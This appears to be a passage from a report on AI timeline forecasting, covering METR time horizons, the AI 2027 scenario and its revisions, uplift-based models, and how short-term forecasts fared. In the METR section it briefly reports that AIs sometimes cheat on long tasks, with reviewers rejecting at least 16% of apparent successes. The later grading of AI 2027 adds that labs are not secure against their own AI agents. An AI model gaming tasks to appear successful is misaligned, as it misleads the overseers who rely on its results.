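The effect on Open Philanthropy's spending seems to have been small, at least in 2022. Cotra wrote that moving the median ten years earlier should in theory shift money towards reducing the risks of AI. But the organisation already wanted to spend more on this than it could, because it had too few people to find and evaluate projects.

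## AI 2027 and forecasts from trends in AI ability

Cotra had to guess how much computation a transformative model would need. Many forecasters now avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend. They often use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems' abilities. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, made such forecasts famous, and its authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later.

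### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task about six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR uses the results to fit a curve for the agent's chance of success at a task of length *t*. In simplified form,

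chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ).

*h* is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *b* describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ must equal 0.25. If *b* is 0.85, *t* is then about a fifth of *h*, so an AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

A two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can work alone for two hours, or do whatever an employee does in that time. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, so they take longer than people who do. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a computer has to be able to score them. The AI's chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but it varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at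 around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AIs have completed programming projects that would take people months or years, provided they could easily check their own results.

### Fitting a doubling time

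METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months for models released between 2019 and 2025.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of February 2025, had a horizon of about 56 minutes. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, which is

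log₂(167 × 60 ÷ 56) ≈ 7.5 doublings

away. At seven months each, they take 52 months and end in mid-2029. The paper's 80% interval for AI that can do month-long software tasks runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, but the authors noted that it could come as soon as early 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for both sets:

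| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure for the new tasks still relies on old measurements of the earliest models. The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, 7.5 doublings take 48 months on the longest trend and 22 months on the shortest.

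The new tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. Long tasks are the least certain part of the measurement. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had exaggerated horizons more for recent models than for older ones. The correction lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). AIs also sometimes cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

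By then the best models could do nearly all of the tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and as of October 2026 it had not published horizons for several of the newest models. A forecaster extending the trend into 2027 therefore had few reliable recent measurements to use.

### How *AI 2027* reached a superhuman coder

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and other colleagues. *AI 2027* is a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its programming in early 2027 and then its research. Superintelligence follows within a year. The story has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down.

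The crucial milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming for AI research much faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. It is similar to the automated coder but somewhat harder to reach. The authors had almost finished the scenario before METR published its trend, so the story's dates did not come from METR's graph. But they supported the dates with two models, and one of these extended METR's line until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. It departed from a simple seven-month doubling in three ways:

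- The doubling time could already have fallen to about four months, as the data from 2024 and 2025 suggested.
- Each doubling could take less time than the one before.
- AIs that were not yet superhuman coders could already be speeding up research.

The other model estimated when AIs would master a set of AI research tests, then added time for what such tests leave out. The two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, who worked on both, put his own median at 2030 because he thought the models might be missing something. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), a co-author of the forecast, expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

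### The dispute over faster-than-exponential curves

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of these models. Its main target was the assumption that the doublings themselves would speed up, which makes the curve faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Even an infinite number of doublings then takes only

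*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*d* months.

If *d* is four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, however short it is today. The table shows how long an AI would need to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work:

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |
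| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that can manage only one-second tasks is just nine months behind one that can manage hour-long tasks. The measurements that are supposed to support the forecast therefore hardly affect it, and the 10% matters far more. titotal argued that there was little evidence for such a curve and that it matched METR's past data poorly.

AI 2027 defended the general shape of its curve with two arguments. The first is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The second is that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show that it has begun to bend or that 10% is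 the right figure.

The data don't settle the matter either. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that also becomes infinite at a fixed date. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The acceleration could be a single change to a faster but steady trend, which over a year or two would look much like a trend that keeps accelerating.

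Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model. In July his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because METR had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. In December the group replaced the model. The new one predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The shape of the curve was still in dispute in August 2026, when the group wrote that disagreement about it could lead to "vastly different predictions".

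### An old mode and a new median

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's single most likely year (his mode) was 2027, and his median was 2028. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The story stayed centred on 2027 partly because changing it would have been "annoying".

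AI 2027 may describe even faster progress because it was written one period at a time, each starting from the last. If a writer always chooses the most likely next step, the story can move faster than the most likely overall outcome. Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 5% chance of being finished in any given month. The most likely month for finishing a stage is always the next one, but finishing both stages within two months is very unlikely.

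The December 2025 model led to newspaper articles about a delay. According to AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all compared the old mode (the most likely year), 2027, with figures from the new model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Counting from 2027 instead makes the delay about three and a half years.

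The four newspapers also presented the forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs, which give later dates. By January 2026, Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035. A reader who mistook that date for Kokotajlo's and compared it with 2027 would see a delay of about seven and a half years. The website's date was the model's result with every input set to its median, rather than the median of many simulations in which the inputs vary, and the two can differ significantly.

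Some journalists also mixed up the milestones. Observer (2026) reported that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match the January medians for the automated coder, which were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland.

The authors were partly responsible for the confusion, because they put the year in the title and, as they admit, did not report their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

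### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions for particular dates, so its authors could check them against events. In early 2026 they estimated that progress on these predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. In August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

The AI 2027 team counts its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", as a success. Programmers began using AI agents on a large scale that winter. AI 2027 also places Chinese AI about six months behind the leading American company, and by one measure the real gap was about seven.

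The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to buying computer chips, but nothing like that seems to have happened. OpenBrain had also made itself secure against organised criminals and disloyal employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are that secure, because neither company is secure against its own AI agents. The least accurate numerical prediction was for public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen. The race between American companies was also closer than in the story. According to AI Futures Project, the leader was at most about two months ahead, while OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months.

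The average pace of 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres, as the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and later passed it. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, was at only 17%. Uplift matters most to the story, which depends on AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters explained that the figure was low because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, which means they had misjudged the present as well as the future.

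The two grades are not strictly comparable because, between the first and the second, the authors dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. So the higher grade may not mean that progress had sped up.

The authors also turned the grade into a forecast. Their figures imply that the story reaches an automated coder about 20 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take about 27 months (20 ÷ 0.75), until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take about 33 months, until early 2028. This assumes that real progress will keep lagging behind the story by the same proportion, even though the story speeds up sharply towards the end.

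### The uplift model of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, the forecasters no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using (log₂3 × 4 ≈ 6.3).

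*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives more weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides. The authors assume that this grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* today, must reach *A* for an automated coder, and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, then the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)).

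Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
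| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters least, because even doubling it adds only about one doubling time to the wait. This is the model's main advantage over time horizons, where an uncertain threshold can move the date by years. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it changes the whole wait proportionally. An error in today's uplift also matters more if the true figure is close to 1. If today's uplift is 1.2 rather than 2, AI now provides a fifth as much extra speed, and the automated coder arrives a year later.

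Several errors can also shift the forecast in the same direction. The automated coder arrives in May 2027 with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, but in January 2031 with an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of eight months.

Estimates of today's uplift do differ this much. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April, employees' answers averaged 4. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between these figures.

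The doubling time relies on weaker evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or a doubling every two months. The forecasters adjusted this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than the company's long-term trend would suggest. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. They argue that employees' exaggeration matters little unless it has been getting worse. This is correct if people always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, since that factor cancels out of the growth rate. But the surveys differed. The earlier figure is the median answer of a group picked for using Anthropic's coding tool the most, and the later one is a geometric mean.

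The group's full model adds the effect of AI on the speed of AI research, and it can also start from time horizons or from revenue. The revenue version assumes that a leading company's revenue keeps rising exponentially as its models improve, and that someone can guess how high it will be when the automated coder exists. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. But the same person had chosen the inputs for each, and all three relied on the same assumptions about the growth of computing power and algorithms, so an error in those assumptions would make all three dates wrong.

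Each forecaster then used their own judgement to adjust the result. Kokotajlo moved it slightly earlier. Lifland moved it later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder | 50% chance | 90% chance |
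|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters used the same model, but the dates by which they were 90% confident an automated coder would arrive are up to forty years apart. They agreed that one could arrive very soon, and disagreed mainly about how long it might take if something goes wrong.

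### As fast as is technically feasible

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition the authors settled on only in August. Their supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the authors had hardly thought about this, and some had assumed that the forecasts excluded such delays.

They consider a forecast that assumes no slowdown more informative than one that also estimates how likely various slowdowns are. A government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. The assumption also separates the forecast from the group's own campaign for slower development. Without it, the forecast would have to account for the possibility that its own publication would persuade governments to act.

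But assuming no slowdown makes the dates earlier than they would be in an unconditional forecast. The 1976 fusion plan's date of 1998 similarly depended on money that Congress never provided. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 on this assumption. If there were a 30% chance that a slowdown would delay it past that date, the unconditional probability would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the median would move from a year before January 2030 to some time after it.

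### The revision of November 2026

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, responded to a METR assessment that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The update calculated that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

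The group now mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, as they define it, will arrive before 2028.

The table lists the medians of the two authors with the longest records:

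| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | AGI | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | Point after which people can no longer change the outcome | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | AGI (for Lifland, transformative AI) | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | AGI | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
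| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

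Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough conversions from the chance he gave for 2040. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at programming faster than they had expected, and moved their AGI medians about a year and a half closer.

Kokotajlo's dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. Such reversals are normal for a forecaster who responds to evidence, but they also show how little the trends had narrowed the range of plausible dates. Lifland's date for the superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years in three months.

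The November dates come from several rough methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The authors also ran their old model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's findings, and got a median of February 2027. That last result deserves the least trust, because the model had given such an outcome a probability of less than 4%. The outcome may be a rare event, but it may equally show that the model is wrong, in which case the few simulations that matched are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for a mistake in the model but could not reach a firm conclusion.

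Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. He also thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months before they did, since the companies had already been describing how fast they were progressing.

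In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the trends themselves. He uses figures from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's graph. The figures cover four months at one company, and METR's assessment was of a different company, for which Naam had little data. Both findings could be true, because an AI that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher a lot of time. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work without human colleagues to correct it, so if AI's performance on real tasks keeps lagging behind its benchmark results, 2027 is too early to expect one.

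## Forecasts one to five years ahead, scored against AI progress

Researchers can soon check forecasts of next year's test scores or company revenues, unlike forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or of AGI in 2050. They have collected many of these short-term forecasts since 2021. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low, while forecasts of how soon people would worry about AI, or hand their work over to it, were more often too early.

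### Early surprises on mathematics tests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time could solve about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt found the 52% forecast surprisingly high. Google's model Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, nearly reaching the level the forecasters had expected for 2025.

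The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that same year. The 169 participants could revise their answers until the end of October, so they had time to learn about Minerva, but AI surprised them too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
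|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups did badly. The experts' Brier score was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' was about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

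These forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did. Across all 38 questions that have come due, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

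### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the coming year. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far from a typical sample. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
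|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
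| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect in large part because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later forecast much higher scores.

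The forecasters missed on Cybench partly because many assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of suggesting that their models could help criminals. A similar assumption may have contributed to another miss. OpenAI raised its own risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which the median forecaster had given a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks forecasters missed this mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help people with little training in biology.

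About half of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure. The survey started from $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion therefore implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, which accounts for the rest of the error.

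The forecasters greatly overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. A few predicted more than 5%, because they thought job losses and fears about AI safety would make AI a major political issue within the year. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake about public attention in 2026. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how closely others follow it.

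### LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath and time horizons

The experts on the LEAP panel gave their first forecasts in the summer of 2025, half a year after the AI Digest survey, and did worse on FrontierMath. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report these medians:

| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
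| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Actual score | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 | – |

The 2025 result was within the range the typical expert considered reasonable, since the median expert saw a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%. The 2026 result was far outside that range, because AI scored above 93%, and the median expert had given a one-in-four chance of that by the end of 2030, four years later.

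The organisers had told the panel that the best score so far was 19%, which Epoch AI measured for the model o4-mini in April 2025. The later respondents to the AI Digest survey had started from OpenAI's own figure of 24% for o3. This may be one reason the panel gave a lower forecast despite having more recent information.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked people to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the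 public 2037. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours, so even at the old seven-month doubling time, AI would reach it in early 2027.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that when AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054.

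LEAP's experts were less pessimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), their median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2040 at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more.

The optimists pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and argued that mathematics is easy to check. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the Millennium problems within a year or a year and a half. The sceptics answered that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and needs new concepts. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was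 very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

The sceptics also used a base rate of one solution in 25 years. If the chance is 1/25 each year, the probability of a solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.96^2.3, or 9%, and the probability by the end of 2030 is 19%. The experts' median forecasts for those dates are almost exactly the same, although the base rate comes from a period when AI contributed nothing. Only their forecast for 2040 is clearly higher than the formula's 46%.

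In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody can predict.

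OpenAI's AI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but wrote that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. In computer science, Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how AI disproved a hypothesis that many other results depended on. P versus NP, a Millennium problem about computing, remains open.

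Few people predicted this. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Hassabis's forecast was also close, though a rival company produced the solution, about twenty months after his statement.

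Despite all this, LEAP may have to score its 2027 question as a "no", because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who explains this rule in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, took it into account and answered 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

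If the question resolves as "no", Mayland's Brier score for 2027 will be 0.0004. Someone who gave a 90% chance because they correctly expected AI to find a proof in 2026 will get a terrible score of 0.81. Mayland's good score will be fair because he answered the question as written, but it won't measure his ability to predict what AI can do. His answer for 2030, which was twice the panel's median, is more informative.

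Other forecasts also depended on such conditions. Seventeen people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI system to solve a Millennium problem or prove it undecidable, in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The question required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 people gave a 1% chance of this happening before July 2025. No AI system had solved one by then, so the low forecast was right.

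### Predictions that came too soon

Some of the most prominent people in AI made the opposite mistake. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and perhaps that of all humans together by 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2025, the best systems still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld. Musk's later dates have not yet passed. He put the chance that AI will exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

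In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had come true inside Anthropic but not in general, and that people had read too much into it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, judges the prediction clearly wrong, mostly because Amodei overestimated how quickly other companies would adopt the tools, but less wrong than the view that nothing much would happen in programming. Around 2023 Amodei also predicted AI that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, considered this basically accurate by early 2026.

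Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. Programmers began using agents on a large scale only that winter, so Altman was early by months for programming and by more for most other occupations. His statement is also hard to score because "might" is compatible with almost any outcome.

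Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by August 2026, only one was correct: that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The incorrect ones include predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. Its 20% success rate is therefore a good reason to be cautious about predictions in headlines, but a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts in general come true.

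### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compared these groups in October 2026, covering the previous 18 months. He ranks superforecasters and the general public as the most mistaken, because they expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to eighteen.

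The strongest evidence against superforecasters comes from the 2022 tournament, but on LEAP their forecasts have been close to the experts'. Their median probability that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by 2030 was 20.5%, against the experts' 20.4%, and in spring 2026 they expected AI to complete long software tasks sooner than the experts did. Their low forecasts in 2022 may have reflected unfamiliarity with AI, which several years of surprises have since reduced.

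Todd's rule for company leaders fits Hassabis's forecast and roughly fits Altman's forecast about programming agents. But the rule is easy to satisfy, because the latest acceptable date is three times as far away as the earliest, and Todd chose it after seeing the results. Under this rule, Amodei's forecast of 90% had until September 2026 to come true, and it is hard to check because it covers all the world's code. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 would remain open until the end of 2027.

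Todd's own forecasts also mostly underestimated progress. For the end of 2026, he forecast scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but AI had already reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. He did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, which the two companies passed by July.

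*AI 2027* is one of the most accurate forecasts on Todd's list, though many readers thought it extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own scenario at 65% for 2025 when averaging over categories of prediction, and 75% when averaging over individual predictions. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

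### Why most capability forecasts were too low

Todd traces many of his errors to reading a logarithmic trend as a linear one. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Two years after the 2% score, a linear trend would reach 10%, while continued doubling would reach 32%. Todd realised late that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* describes people's general tendency to extend trends in a straight line, and gives solar power as another example. This tendency can't fully explain forecasting errors, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

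Doubling has to stop before a score reaches 100%, so analysts often extrapolate the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. On FrontierMath, the score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year, and the odds almost tripled, from 0.23 to 0.69. The table shows what each method predicts if the next eight and a half months bring the same improvement:

| Method | Score predicted for September 2026 |
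|---|---|
| Add the same number of points | 62% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor | 67% |
| Actual score | 94% |

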